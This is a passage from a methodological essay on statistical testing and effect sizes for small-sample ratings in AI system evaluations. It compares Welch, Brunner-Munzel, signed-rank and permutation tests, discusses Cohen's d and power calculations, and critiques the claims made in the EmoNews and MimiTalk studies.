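A new system often divides opinion more than a baseline does, so its ratings vary more. The standard t-test and the Mann-Whitney test can then both give misleading p-values, particularly if the groups also differ in size. The t-test pools the two variances, giving more weight to the larger group. If the smaller group has more varied ratings, the pooled variance is too low, and chance differences look significant too often. The Mann-Whitney test has a similar problem because the formula for the standard deviation of U assumes identical distributions.

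The next table gives false-positive rates for large samples of normally distributed scores with equal means, where one system's standard deviation is twice the other's.

| Group sizes | Mann-Whitney | t-test | Welch's t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with larger spread is half the size of the other | 9% | 11% | 5% |
| Equal groups | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Group with larger spread is twice the size of the other | 3% | 2% | 5% |

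Karch simulated a case of this kind and found that the Mann-Whitney test had a false-positive rate of about 9%, which did not fall as the samples grew. Karch describes the larger group as having the larger spread, but the formula gives 3% for that arrangement, so the description probably reverses the groups. Equal group sizes remove most of the problem in this example, but not in extreme ones, such as the earlier comparison between a system with only 3s and one with only 1s and 5s.

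Welch's t-test fixes the problem for means by not pooling the variances. It divides the difference between the means by √(s²/a + s²/b), where each term uses that system's own variance s², and adjusts the degrees of freedom. When the groups are the same size, it gives the same t as the ordinary test and a slightly higher p-value. Fagerland and colleagues recommend it for most of the outcomes they simulated. Its false-positive rate fell outside 4% to 6% in only 6.8% of settings, and it had nearly as much power as the ordinary t-test when the groups were equal.

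De Winter and Dodou advise against Welch's test for five-point items because it had higher error rates in their simulations. But when they measured false positives, they gave both groups the same distribution, so pooling the variances was always correct. Their advice suits a researcher who knows that the spreads are equal, but nobody knows this about a new system, so Welch's test is the safer default.

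The Brunner-Munzel test makes the same repair for ranks. For each rating, the researcher calculates the share of the other system's ratings that it beats, with ties counting one half. One system's shares average U/(ab), which estimates the probability of superiority. The test then uses the variances of these shares, v for the first system and w for the second:

statistic = (U/(ab) − ½) / √(v/a + w/b)

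In Karch's simulations, the false-positive rate of the Brunner-Munzel test never exceeded 6%, while the rate for Mann-Whitney ranged from 3.2% to 10.2% even in the largest samples. Brunner-Munzel lost little power by comparison. When the two distributions were identical except for a shift, the tests' power differed by 1.4 percentage points on average, although Mann-Whitney's was up to 10 points higher for skewed data in unequal groups.

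### Very small groups and permutation tests

The repairs estimate more from the data, and this can backfire when there are very few ratings. Take the eight ratings from the earlier example, with 2, 3, 3 and 4 for system A and 3, 4, 5 and 5 for system B. Different tests give very different p-values for them:

| Test | p |
|---|---|
| Mann-Whitney, exact | .20 |
| Difference in means, permutation test | .20 |
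| Brunner-Munzel, permutation version | .20 |
| Mann-Whitney, normal approximation | .13 |
| Welch's t-test | .10 |
| Ordinary t-test | .09 |
| Brunner-Munzel, t approximation | .06 |

The exact Mann-Whitney test is a permutation test. A permutation test can use any other statistic instead, including the difference in means. If the two distributions are identical, the false-positive rate of a test at the 5% level cannot exceed 5%, whatever their shape and however small the sample.

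Suppose that normality matters, that ten ratings are too few for the central limit theorem, and that nobody can check whether the data are normal. A rank test is still not the only option, because a permutation test can compare means without assuming normality or discarding the size of the differences. Permuting the plain difference in means does not solve the problem of unequal spreads, but researchers can permute Welch's t or the Brunner-Munzel statistic instead.

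With four ratings per system, the approximate Brunner-Munzel test gives a p-value less than a third of the exact one. If one system had won every pair, all the shares would have been 0 or 1, their variances would have been zero, and the test would have divided by zero. Karch recommends the permutation version for groups of fewer than ten and considers the approximation reasonable for groups of ten or more.

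Fagerland and colleagues are more skeptical about groups of ten. In their simulations, the approximate version missed the 5% target by an average of 0.6 to 0.75 percentage points on the shorter scales. This error was small, but it was the largest among the four main tests. The researchers also rejected the permutation version because it gave false-positive rates of 6.5% to 9.8% on a three-value scale. These rates are weak evidence against the test, because most of the settings behind them used two identical distributions, for which a correctly calculated permutation test cannot exceed 5%. The program may have miscounted regroupings that tied with the observed data, which are very common with three possible values.

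### When the same person rates both systems

If each person rates both systems, or both systems answer the same prompts, the analysis should use the difference within each pair. The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. The rank test for pairs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, drops the differences that are zero, ranks the rest by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If neither system is better, each non-zero difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so n of them have 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs.

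The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, where n is the number of differences left after ties are dropped. Suppose six people rate both systems, five prefer the new one, and one rates them the same. Dropping the tie leaves five differences, so the exact p-value cannot be lower than 2/32, or .0625. If the sixth person had also preferred the new system, p would have been .031. Ties are common on a five-point item, so a study of ten people may have only six or seven usable differences.

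Meek and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating 27,850 sets of 5, 10 or 15 ratings and comparing each set with a fixed value, which involves the same calculation as testing paired differences against zero. With ten five-point ratings and a true difference of one point, the t-test had a power of about 82% and the signed-rank test about 69%. But the signed-rank test had a false-positive rate of only 1.9%, compared with 4.1% for the t-test, and some of its lower power comes from this lower rate rather than from information lost by ranking. With 15 ratings, the powers were 96% and 93%. All the simulated ratings came from binomial distributions, which have a single peak, so the results may not apply to systems that some raters score high and others score low.

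Derrick and White, in *Comparing two samples from an individual Likert question*, simulated paired ratings and included Pratt's modified signed-rank test, which keeps zero differences while assigning ranks and drops them afterwards. In one setting, ten people rated both systems, their underlying opinions of the two correlated at .75, and the systems differed by about half a standard deviation. Pratt's test had a power of 42%, the paired t-test 40%, the ordinary signed-rank test 30%, and the Mann-Whitney test, which ignores the pairing, 8%. Derrick and White concluded that the paired t-test is "not inappropriate" if the response options are equally spaced. Simsek reverses this conclusion, citing the paper as showing that the paired t-test is not appropriate.

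The signed-rank test requires more than ordinal data, although researchers choose it because they consider their ratings ordinal. It compares the sizes of differences, so it treats a change from 1 to 3 as larger than a change from 4 to 5. A researcher who trusts only the order of the ratings would have to use the sign test, which counts how many people preferred each system.

### Whether ratings have equal steps

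The remaining premise is that ratings are ordinal, so their means are meaningless. This premise does not depend on sample size. If ten ratings should not be averaged because the steps between rating points may be unequal, the same objection applies to averaging ten thousand.

The rule goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 divided measurements into nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales and listed the statistics that suit each. Williams (2021) explains in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that for ordinal data, the codes 1, 2, 3, 4 are no more correct than 0, 2, 3, 4. A statistic is therefore acceptable under Stevens's rule only if every coding that preserves the order leads to the same conclusion.

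Karch gives an example in which the result of Welch's test depends on how the outcomes are coded. In a control group, 20% of patients do not improve, 30% improve slightly, 30% improve substantially and 20% lose all their symptoms. In the therapy group, the figures are 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. With codes from 1 to 4, the means are identical. If "no improvement" is coded as 0 instead of 1, the therapy group has the higher mean (2.35 against 2.30), and with 10,000 patients per group Welch's test gives p = .005. The Mann-Whitney test shows no difference under either coding.

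Recoding the answers can change which mean is higher only if the distributions cross. They cross here because the therapy group has fewer patients at both extremes. If the systems have a consistent order across the whole range of ratings, the better one has the higher mean under every coding that keeps the order of the answers. The table of rating counts shows whether the order is consistent, and therefore whether the objection matters for a particular study.

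Williams separates Stevens's rule from the statistical assumptions of a test. The t-test makes assumptions about independence, spread and the shape of the distribution, but not about the level of measurement, so its p-value can be accurate even if the difference in means is hard to interpret. Williams also argues that adding up several items does not turn ordinal data into interval data, as is often claimed. Adding items can make the scores look more normal, but it does not show that the steps are equal. By this standard, Matsuura and colleagues already assumed equal steps in EmoNews when they averaged three items into an engagement score, and again whenever they calculated Cohen's d. Using a rank test for the p-value did not remove that assumption from the analysis.

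### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression avoids the choice of codes. It assumes that each person has an opinion on a continuous scale, usually with a normal distribution, and that thresholds cut this scale into the response options. For a five-point item there are four thresholds:

probability of a rating of k or lower = Φ(threshold k − system effect)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the baseline gets each of the five ratings 20% of the time, so the thresholds are at −0.84, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.84. A new system whose effect is 0.5 would then get about 9% 1s, 14% 2s, 18% 3s, 23% 4s and 37% 5s. The single effect describes all five changes, and the thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. Researchers can also add effects for raters and prompts, as in any mixed-effects model. A common variant uses a logistic distribution instead of a normal one, and a standard test of the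 system effect in that model is essentially the Mann-Whitney test.

*Analyzing Ordinal Data with Metric Models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) argues that treating ratings as ordinary numbers can produce false positives, hide real differences and even reverse their direction. It recommends ordered-probit models, which assume that thresholds divide a continuous range of opinion into ratings. For example, suppose the thresholds on a five-point scale are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Opinions of system A have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while opinions of system B have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. B has the higher average opinion but the lower average rating, 4.23 against 4.48, because enthusiastic users of B cannot give more than a 5. A Mann-Whitney test would not reveal B's advantage, since each system has the higher rating in about half the pairs, counting ties as half.

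Defenders of ordinary averages reply that ratings are close enough to interval data in practice, and they can cite simulations. Derrick and White simulated ratings by cutting normally distributed opinions at thresholds, as ordinal regression assumes, and the paired t-test performed well. But they gave both systems the same spread of opinion, so their simulation could not have produced the reversal, which depends on unequal spreads. Fagerland and colleagues varied the spread, but they studied counts, where the steps between values are known to be equal.

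The reversal is also not clearly a mistake. B's advantage lies in opinions above 4.5, which all become 5s, and the model infers how far above 4.5 they are by assuming that opinions are normally distributed. About 11% of B's ratings are 1s or 2s, while A gets almost none. A company that wants to avoid angry users could reasonably prefer A, which has the higher average rating. Ordinal regression is most useful when researchers care about the underlying opinion and have enough data to estimate its spread for each system.

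Twenty ratings are rarely enough for that. The simplest model has four thresholds and one system effect to estimate, and allowing unequal spreads adds another parameter. If nobody chooses a 1, the data cannot determine the lowest threshold. If the systems' ratings do not overlap, as almost happened with the emotion item in EmoNews, the estimated effect is infinite. Bayesian versions of the model avoid infinite estimates by adding prior assumptions about plausible values, but with so little data those assumptions strongly influence the result.

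### Simulations for 15 to 100 paired scores

The most extensive recent simulations for AI evaluation accompany evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods automatically. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated pass-or-fail results, scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. The designs were paired, meaning both systems handled the same test cases. The rating distributions included some piled up at one end of the scale and some split between the extremes. The table shows how the main tests performed on ratings, averaged over all scenarios, with power given for true differences of 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations.

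| Test | False positives | Highest rate in any scenario | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank test | 4.1% | 8.7% | 47% |
| Paired t-test | 4.7% | 9.0% | 49% |
| Permutation test | 2.7% | 8.0% | 43% |
| Sign test | 2.5% | 6.3% | 41% |
| Bootstrap | 5.7% | 12.7% | 52% |

The highest rates for the signed-rank test and the t-test are probably noise. Arawjo ran 300 simulated studies in each of several hundred scenarios, so even a perfect test would reach about 9% in some scenario by chance. For ratings, Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test because it is slightly more conservative in small samples, assumes no particular distribution and is already familiar to researchers. The paired t-test did about as well. For pass-or-fail results, Arawjo recommends a version of McNemar's test, which compares how many cases only one system passed with how many only the other passed.

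Arawjo warns most strongly about bootstrap confidence intervals, which other methodologists have recommended to researchers in human-computer interaction. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed data with replacement, recalculates the average each time and reports the range of the middle 95% of those averages. In small samples this range is too narrow. If all the ratings are 5, for example, every new sample is identical and the interval has no width. With 15 pairs of five-point ratings, the basic bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference 91% of the time. With 15 pairs of pass-or-fail results, they contained it only 63% of the time. A "smooth" variant, which adds a little random noise, reached 95% for ratings, but its intervals became too wide as samples grew.

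Several other intervals came close to 95% coverage for 15 pairs of ratings. The ordinary t interval reached 94.2%, a t interval on a transformed scale 94.9%, and a Bayesian interval with weak prior assumptions 95.3%. Arawjo chose the Bayesian interval for ratings because it was also narrower. For pass-or-fail results, Arawjo chose the Bonett-Price interval, an adjusted version of the standard formula whose coverage was at least 90% in every scenario. Arawjo also checked the methods on real benchmark results, but only for pass-or-fail outcomes and continuous scores, because large benchmarks with five-point ratings were hard to find.

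With fewer than 15 observations, evalstats reports no statistics. Arawjo describes this cutoff as only loosely informed by the simulations, where it was hardest to control false positives without losing power at about that size. A separate finding about correcting AI judges with very few human labels also influenced it. The cutoff is a sensible precaution, but there is no sudden change at 15, and exact tests remain valid below it.

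EmoNews has ten conversations per system, so it falls below the cutoff. Its design may also be unsuitable for the package, because Arawjo has not yet validated the package's intervals for separate groups. Fagerland and colleagues simulated separate groups with ten observations each and five possible values. Welch's 95% intervals contained the true difference in means 94.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the basic bootstrap. For the emotion item in EmoNews, a t interval for the 2.4-point difference runs from about 1.7 to 3.1 points.

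## Cohen's d and other measures of the size of a difference

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the number of ratings, so it can't show how much better one system is. A difference of 2.4 points can show this, at least to readers who know the scale has five points. Many researchers also report Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, so it doesn't depend on the questionnaire's units. EmoNews relies on d for its claim that emotional speech improved engagement, because the Mann-Whitney test found no significant difference.

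### How to calculate d

The full formula for d is:

d = (mean of B − mean of A) / pooled standard deviation

pooled standard deviation = √(((a − 1) × variance of A + (b − 1) × variance of B) / (a + b − 2))

Here a and b are the numbers of ratings. When the groups are the same size, the pooled variance is the average of the two variances.

For the eight ratings from the earlier example (2, 3, 3 and 4 for system A, and 3, 4, 5 and 5 for system B), the means are 3 and 4.25, and the variances are 0.67 and 0.92. The pooled standard deviation is √0.79 = 0.89, so d = 1.25 / 0.89 = 1.40. System B's average rating is 1.4 pooled standard deviations higher than system A's.

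In small samples, d is too large on average. The standard deviation is itself an estimate, which is sometimes too low and sometimes too high, and dividing by a number that is too low raises d more than dividing by one that is too high lowers it. Hedges' g corrects for this:

g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(a + b) − 9))

With four ratings per system, the correction reduces d by 13%, from 1.40 to 1.22. With ten per system it reduces d by 4%, and with fifty by less than 1%.

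The correction removes the average bias but does nothing about the uncertainty of a single estimate, which is far larger. A common approximation for the standard error is:

standard error of d = √((a + b)/(ab) + d² / (2(a + b)))

The first term reflects uncertainty about the means, and the second reflects uncertainty about the standard deviation. *Mean Differences*, a guide to the many versions of d, calculates the 95% confidence interval as d plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

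### The engagement result in EmoNews

For engagement, Matsuura and colleagues report d = .824, which Hedges' correction reduces to .79. The standard error is √(.200 + .017) = .47, so the 95% interval for d runs from about −.09 to 1.74. The new system could be anywhere from slightly less engaging than the baseline to far more engaging.

Matsuura and colleagues treat the size of this difference as a reason to think that emotional speech helps. However, "large" and "not significant" describe the same uncertain result, because d is not evidence separate from the p-value. With ten conversations per system, the t statistic is d × √5, so the t-test's p-value of .08 follows from d alone.

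Large values of d are also fairly common in samples this small. If two systems are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, 9% of studies with ten conversations per system will find a d of at least .8 in one direction or the other, and 28% will find at least .5.

The number of turns had almost the same effect size, .831, but it comes from the same twenty conversations, so it does not independently confirm the other result. If a few talkative people happened to use the new system, they could have raised both outcomes. Extra turns can also have other causes, such as having to repeat a question.

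Emotional speech may still affect engagement. The best single estimate is an advantage of about .8 standard deviations, and most of the interval lies above zero. Concluding from p = .090 that the voice makes no difference would be a worse mistake than the one Matsuura and colleagues made. The cautious suggestion in their discussion section is close to what the data support, but the abstract's claim of better engagement is not. They could accurately have written that engagement scores were higher for the new system in this sample, but that the study was too small to establish a difference.

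### Why significant estimates from small samples are too large

With ten independent observations per system, a t-test is significant only if d is at least .94 in either direction, because the critical value of t is 2.10 and 2.10 / √5 = .94. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* calls this threshold the critical effect size and suggests reporting it when researchers did not plan their sample size.

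Suppose the true d is .3. With ten conversations per system, an estimate must be at least .94 in size to be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction is more than three times the true value (.94 / .3 = 3.1). If researchers publish or emphasize only their significant results, readers will see only these exaggerated estimates.

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) propose calculating how misleading a significant result is likely to be. The researcher assumes a true effect and imagines repeating the study many times. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant estimates that have the wrong sign.

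The table applies this idea to studies with ten normally distributed scores per system, counting only significant estimates in the right direction.

| True d | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | 10% | 1.2 | 4.0 times |
| .5 | 19% | 1.2 | 2.5 times |
| .8 | 40% | 1.3 | 1.7 times |

The average significant estimate is almost the same in all three rows because it depends mostly on how large an estimate has to be to reach significance, and very little on the true difference. When the true d is .3, about one significant result in twenty favors the wrong system.

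Even a study of thousands of people can be too small if the true effect is small. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had a girl as their first child 56% of the time, compared with 48% for other parents, a significant difference (p = .015). But earlier research had found that the share of girls rarely varies by more than 1 or 2 percentage points, whatever the cause. If the true difference were 1 point, significant estimates from surveys like this one would be about eight times too large on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

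That example also shows why the assumed effect has to come from outside the study. If the researcher had used the observed 8 points in the calculation, the survey would have appeared to have reasonable power and little exaggeration. Gelman and Carlin calculate an exaggeration ratio of only 1.12 at 80% power, and they find that exaggeration becomes a serious problem when power falls below about 50%.

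For a new kind of chatbot, an outside estimate of the effect may be hard to find. As a rough guide, *Effect Sizes*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, reports a median effect of d = .43 in meta-analyses of published psychology studies. With ten observations per group, d must be at least twice that to be significant. The published median is probably too high itself, since journals tend to prefer significant results.

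Statisticians disagree about how useful these calculations are. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Daniël Lakens and co-authors accept that selection inflates estimates but prefer to report the critical effect size or an estimate corrected for bias. They also recommend testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size instead of calculating how often its sign is wrong. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, goes further and calls Type S errors conceptually incoherent. In a reply included in that post, Andrew Gelman regrets having called the calculations mainly "rhetorical" and still recommends them for regular use. Gelman rarely needs them, because they are mainly for understanding results that someone has selected for significance.

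For small evaluations, the critical effect size is more practical than the exaggeration ratio because it can be calculated without guessing the true difference. If only values of d above .94 could have been significant, for example, a reader can see that a significant d of 1.1 may be far too high. The exaggeration ratio is worth adding when earlier studies give a believable range for the true effect.

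In EmoNews, one of the two main results, the emotion item, has d = 3.07, with an interval from about 1.8 to 4.4. Even if the true value were 2, nearly every study of this size would find a significant difference, so selecting for significance would exaggerate the estimate little. The other main result, the engagement score, was not significant, but picking out a result because it is "large" also selects for size. If the true d is .3, any estimate of at least .8 is at least about 2.7 times the true value.

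### Why d values are hard to compare

Researchers use d partly to compare results from different questionnaires. But d depends on both the difference in means and the spread of the scores, and the spread can vary between studies for reasons unrelated to the systems.

The emotion item in EmoNews had a difference of 2.4 points and a d of 3.07, so the pooled standard deviation was 2.4 / 3.07 = 0.78 points. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the same difference would give a d of 2.0. The baseline's average of 1.7 was close to the bottom of the scale, where ratings have little room to vary. Ratings can also vary little because the participants are alike, for example if they all work in the same laboratory.

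In *Standardized or simple effect size*, Baguley (2009) describes a case in which dividing by the standard deviation reversed a comparison. Researchers measured how much people slow down when responding to a sound they have just ignored. Older adults slowed down by 86 milliseconds and younger adults by 53, but d was .58 for the older group and .83 for the younger. The older adults' response times varied more, so their larger slowdown gave a smaller d.

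Measurement error also increases the spread. Baguley gives a correction for it:

corrected d = observed d / √reliability

For the EmoNews engagement score, the estimated alpha within each system is .83, so the corrected value is .824 / √.83 = .90. This estimates what d would be if the three items measured engagement without error. The correction multiplies both ends of the interval by the same factor, so the result is no more certain than before. The corrected value is also only as accurate as the reliability estimate, and Cronbach's alpha leaves out some sources of error, such as differences between raters.

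Brandmaier (2026), in *Rethinking Cohen's d*, suggests reading d as "detectability", because d measures how noticeable a difference is with a particular instrument and study design. The name fits, because a better questionnaire raises d even when users' opinions of the system have not changed.

Averaging raises d in the same way. Suppose two systems differ by half a standard deviation when one person rates each conversation, so d = .50. The team then has five people rate each conversation and averages their ratings. If the intraclass correlation is .3, the variance of these averages is:

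(1 + 4 × .3) / 5 = .44

The standard deviation therefore falls to √.44 = .66 of what it was, and d rises from .50 to .50 / .66 = .75, although the difference in points is the same. With ten raters d would be .82, and it would approach .91 as the number of raters increased without limit.

The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/tdunpaired* shows the same problem in an experiment in which each person gave 50 responses under each of two conditions. Averaging each person's responses before calculating d gave a value of .84, and such values tend to increase with the number of responses. Collecting more ratings is worthwhile because it makes the averages more precise, but a d based on averages from five raters is not comparable with a d based on single ratings.

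This affects comparisons even within EmoNews, where the engagement score averages three items and the emotion, usefulness and consistency scores each come from a single item. If the three engagement items have equal spreads and show equal differences between the systems, each one alone would have a d of about .71.

When the same people rate both systems (a paired design), some researchers calculate d by dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences instead of the standard deviation of the ratings. If the two sets of ratings have equal standard deviations and a correlation of r, this paired d equals the usual one divided by √(2(1 − r)). With r = .75, a d of .50 becomes .71. The two versions are equal when r = .50, and the paired version is smaller when r is below .50. A paper that reports d for paired ratings should therefore state which standard deviation it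 used.

### Small, medium and large

The usual labels for d come from Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who introduced it. He suggested .2 for a small effect, .5 for a medium one and .8 for a large one, to help researchers plan studies. They have to assume an effect size to calculate power, and often have no data to base it on.

Cohen illustrated the labels with girls' heights. The difference between 15- and 16-year-olds was small, between 14- and 18-year-olds medium, and between 13- and 18-year-olds large. He meant a medium effect to be visible to the naked eye. But he called the definitions arbitrary, warned that people might take them as absolute, and recommended them only when a researcher had no better basis for choosing a value.

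Researchers later began using the labels to interpret finished studies, as Matsuura and colleagues do. Baguley advises against this and recommends comparing an effect with other effects in the same field. For a spoken news assistant, a useful comparison might be how much engagement improves when the speech recognizer makes half as many errors. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, also criticize arbitrary standards and recommend comparing effects with well-understood benchmarks or considering their concrete consequences. They add that their own benchmarks apply only to reliably estimated effects. The engagement result does not meet that condition, because its interval contains zero and all three of Cohen's values.

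A very large d can also be suspicious. *Effect Sizes* discusses a well-known study in which parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. The drop corresponds to a d of about 2, roughly the difference in height between men and women in the Netherlands. If hunger or fatigue affected decisions that strongly, everyone would already know about it. Later work found that the cases were not heard in random order, which is a more plausible explanation for the drop.

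The d for the emotion item is even larger, at 3.07, but it is plausible because the item asks whether the system varied its emotional tone, and the baseline has only one tone. *Effect Sizes* notes that the few psychological effects close to 2 are almost true by definition, such as the finding that groups reject people who deviate from them. The emotion result is similar. It confirms that listeners noticed the feature, which the researchers needed to check, but it does not show that the feature made the assistant better.

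### A d above 2 for a difference of two tokens

Liu and Yu (2025), in *MimiTalk*, compared 121 interviews conducted by an AI system with 1,271 conducted by people, from a collection of media interviews. For one outcome, the length of the interviewer's sentences in tokens (words or pieces of words), d was 2.307, with an interval from 1.94 to 2.89. They write that this confirms "substantial practical importance" because the whole interval lies above .8.

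The AI's sentences averaged 16.5 tokens and the human interviewers' 14.5. The difference is two tokens, or about one or two words.

The same paper lists standard deviations of about 11.5 tokens, which would make d only .17. Most likely, these standard deviations describe individual sentences, while the test compared the averages of whole interviews. An average over many sentences varies much less than a single sentence, so dividing by the standard deviation of the averages gives a much larger d.

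Pooling the standard deviations probably affects d too. The published t and d together imply that the averages varied about six times as much among the AI interviews as among the human ones. Human interviews outnumber AI interviews by more than ten to one, so the pooled standard deviation is much closer to that of the human interviews. The same difference would give a d of about 0.8 if divided by the AI interviews' standard deviation, and about 4.6 if divided by the human interviews'.

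None of these values measures whether two extra tokens are useful. Liu and Yu interpret the longer sentences as more detailed questions. When they matched AI and human interviews on length and topic, the effect on average sentence length was slightly negative, and they interpret the shorter sentences as more concise. Sentence length is not a measure of interview quality if an AI interviewer gets credit for both longer and shorter sentences.

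With 1,392 interviews, chance is not a plausible explanation for the original difference. But the AI interviews were semi-structured research interviews, while the comparison interviews came from the media, where interviewers have different aims, topics and guests. Much of the difference may therefore have nothing to do with AI, even if the confidence interval for d is narrow.

### Probability of superiority, rank-biserial correlation and Cliff's delta

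Cohen's d compares means, so a rank test needs a different effect size. The simplest is the probability of superiority, estimated as U / (a × b). For engagement, the new system's U of 72.5 gives an estimate of 72.5%.

The rank-biserial correlation rescales this to run from −1 to 1. It is the share of pairs that one system wins minus the share that it loses:

rank-biserial correlation = 2 × probability of superiority − 1

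For engagement, this is 2 × .725 − 1 = .45. Cliff's delta is the same quantity under another name, so reporting both adds no information.

If the scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, d also determines the probability of superiority. The difference between two random scores, one from each system, has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score, so:

probability of superiority = Φ(d / √2)

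The better system wins 56% of comparisons when d is .2, 64% when it is .5, 71% when it is .8 and 92% when it is 2. Cohen called a d of .8 "large", but the worse system still wins nearly three in ten comparisons at that size.

The next table compares this prediction with the actual results for EmoNews, assuming that each published U belongs to the baseline.

| Outcome | Cohen's d | Predicted from d | Actual, from U | Cliff's delta |
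|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG evaluation | .301 | 58.4% | 57.5% | .15 |
| Task achievement 1 | .206 | 55.8% | 58.0% | .16 |
| Task achievement 2 | .070 | 52.0% | 49.0% | −.02 |
| Speech emotion appropriateness | 3.070 | 98.5% | 98.5% | .97 |
| Engagement | .824 | 72.0% | 72.5% | .45 |
| Number of turns | .831 | 72.2% | 73.5% | .47 |

The two measures, d and U, agree closely for engagement and speech emotion. They rank the first two rows differently. The RAG item has the larger d, but the new system won slightly more pairs on task achievement. In the third row, the new system won slightly less than half of the pairs. The paper prints every d as a positive number, so the means may also have favored the baseline in that row. These discrepancies are too small to affect any conclusion.

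The probability of superiority is as uncertain as d. Applying the same formula to the ends of d's interval for engagement gives a range of about 47% to 89%.

Extreme values and skewed ratings cause larger discrepancies between d and the probability of superiority. Suppose ten conversations with a baseline last 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7 turns, and each of the new system's ten conversations is one turn longer. The means differ by 1 turn, d is .93, and the probability of superiority is 73.5%, the same as for the number of turns in EmoNews. If one user of the new system had taken 40 turns instead of 8, the difference between the means would rise to 4.2 turns, but d would fall to .55 because the standard deviation would increase by a larger factor. The probability of superiority would still be 73.5%.

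The two measures can also give opposite results. In the earlier comparison of twenty 4s with fourteen 5s and six 1s, the system with the 4s has the higher mean (d = .15), but the other system scores higher in 70% of the pairs.

Rank-based measures also have limits. When every rating of one system is higher than every rating of the other, the probability of superiority is 100%, whether the ratings are 2s and 3s or 1s and 5s. The speech emotion result is close to 100%. Averaging over more raters also raises the probability of superiority. When averaging over five raters raises d from .50 to .75, the probability rises from 64% to 70%. Switching from d to a rank-based measure therefore does not make studies with different numbers of raters comparable.

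Ties on a five-point item can make the probability of superiority misleading. In Karch's therapy example, the therapy patient did better in 64% of pairs and the rest were ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives a probability of superiority of 82%. A reader could take this to mean that 18% of comparisons favored the control group, when none did. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately avoids this.

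### The difference in scale points

Baguley argues that researchers should usually report the raw difference with a confidence interval, and use standardized measures such as d only when they have a specific reason. The raw difference does not change when the spread does, it is easier to calculate, and its units mean something to people who know the scale. Most researchers understand that a two-point shift on a five-point scale is large, because it can take someone from an extreme opinion to a neutral one. A d of .25 could be a big shift among people whose answers vary a lot or a tiny shift among people whose answers hardly vary.

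The emotion result in EmoNews is easier to judge this way. The average rose from 1.7, between "strongly disagree" and "disagree", to 4.1, just above "agree". The interval for the difference runs from about 1.7 to 3.1 points, and even the lower end is a substantial change. A d of 3.07 means the two systems' ratings barely overlapped, which readers can also see from the 98.5 pairs out of 100.

The main argument for d is that studies use different scales, so combining a study that used five-point items with one that used seven-point items requires a common unit. Baguley accepts this but points to a simpler option, the percentage of the maximum possible difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible difference is 4 points, so a difference of 2.4 points is 60% of the maximum. On a scale from 1 to 7, 60% is 3.6 points. This percentage does not depend on the spread of the ratings, but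 it assumes that a given share of one scale is comparable to the same share of the other.

Like d, raw differences assume equal steps between response options. A researcher who doubts the assumption can report the probability of superiority instead.

A team does not have to choose a single measure if it publishes the mean, standard deviation and number of conversations for each system, because readers can then calculate the raw difference, d and their intervals. Matsuura and colleagues give both means as numbers only for speech emotion. For engagement, they write that the average was around 3, so readers cannot tell how many points a d of .824 represents. If the standard deviation was 0.8, the new system scored about 0.7 points higher, with an interval from −0.1 to 1.4. If it was 0.5, the difference was 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.9.

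## Power, null results and ways to get more from few ratings

The interval for engagement in EmoNews is wide because ten conversations per system are too few to measure a difference of ordinary size. Before recruiting anyone, Matsuura and colleagues could have worked this out with a power calculation, which needs only a significance threshold, a number of conversations and an assumed true difference.

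### What ten conversations per system can detect

With ten independent conversations per system and a true d of .8, a t-test has a power of only about 40%. Power reaches 80% only when the true d is about 1.3. For other differences, the number of conversations per system that gives 80% power at a threshold of .05 is approximately:

n = 15.7 / d² + 1

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². A result is significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that point for 80% of results to pass it. The extra 1 allows for having to estimate the standard deviation.

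| True d | Power with 10 per system | Needed per system, t-test | Needed per system, rank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| .8 | 40% | 26 | 27 |
| .5 | 19% | 64 | 67 |
| .2 | 7% | 394 | 412 |

The last column assumes normally distributed scores, for which the rank test needs about 5% more data than the t-test. The size of the difference matters far more than the choice of test, because halving d roughly quadruples the required sample.

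Choosing d is the difficult part. A sensible choice is the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as whether to replace the old system. If that difference is half a point and ratings have a standard deviation of one point, d is .5. An estimate from an earlier small study is a poor choice because significant estimates from small samples are usually exaggerated.

A better design can reduce these numbers. If each person uses both systems and the two ratings correlate at .5, 34 people give 80% power to detect a d of .5. They hold 68 conversations in total, compared with 128 when every conversation comes from a different person. Averaging the ratings of several raters per conversation can also raise d. In the earlier example, five raters raised it from .50 to .75, so each system needs 29 conversations instead of 64.

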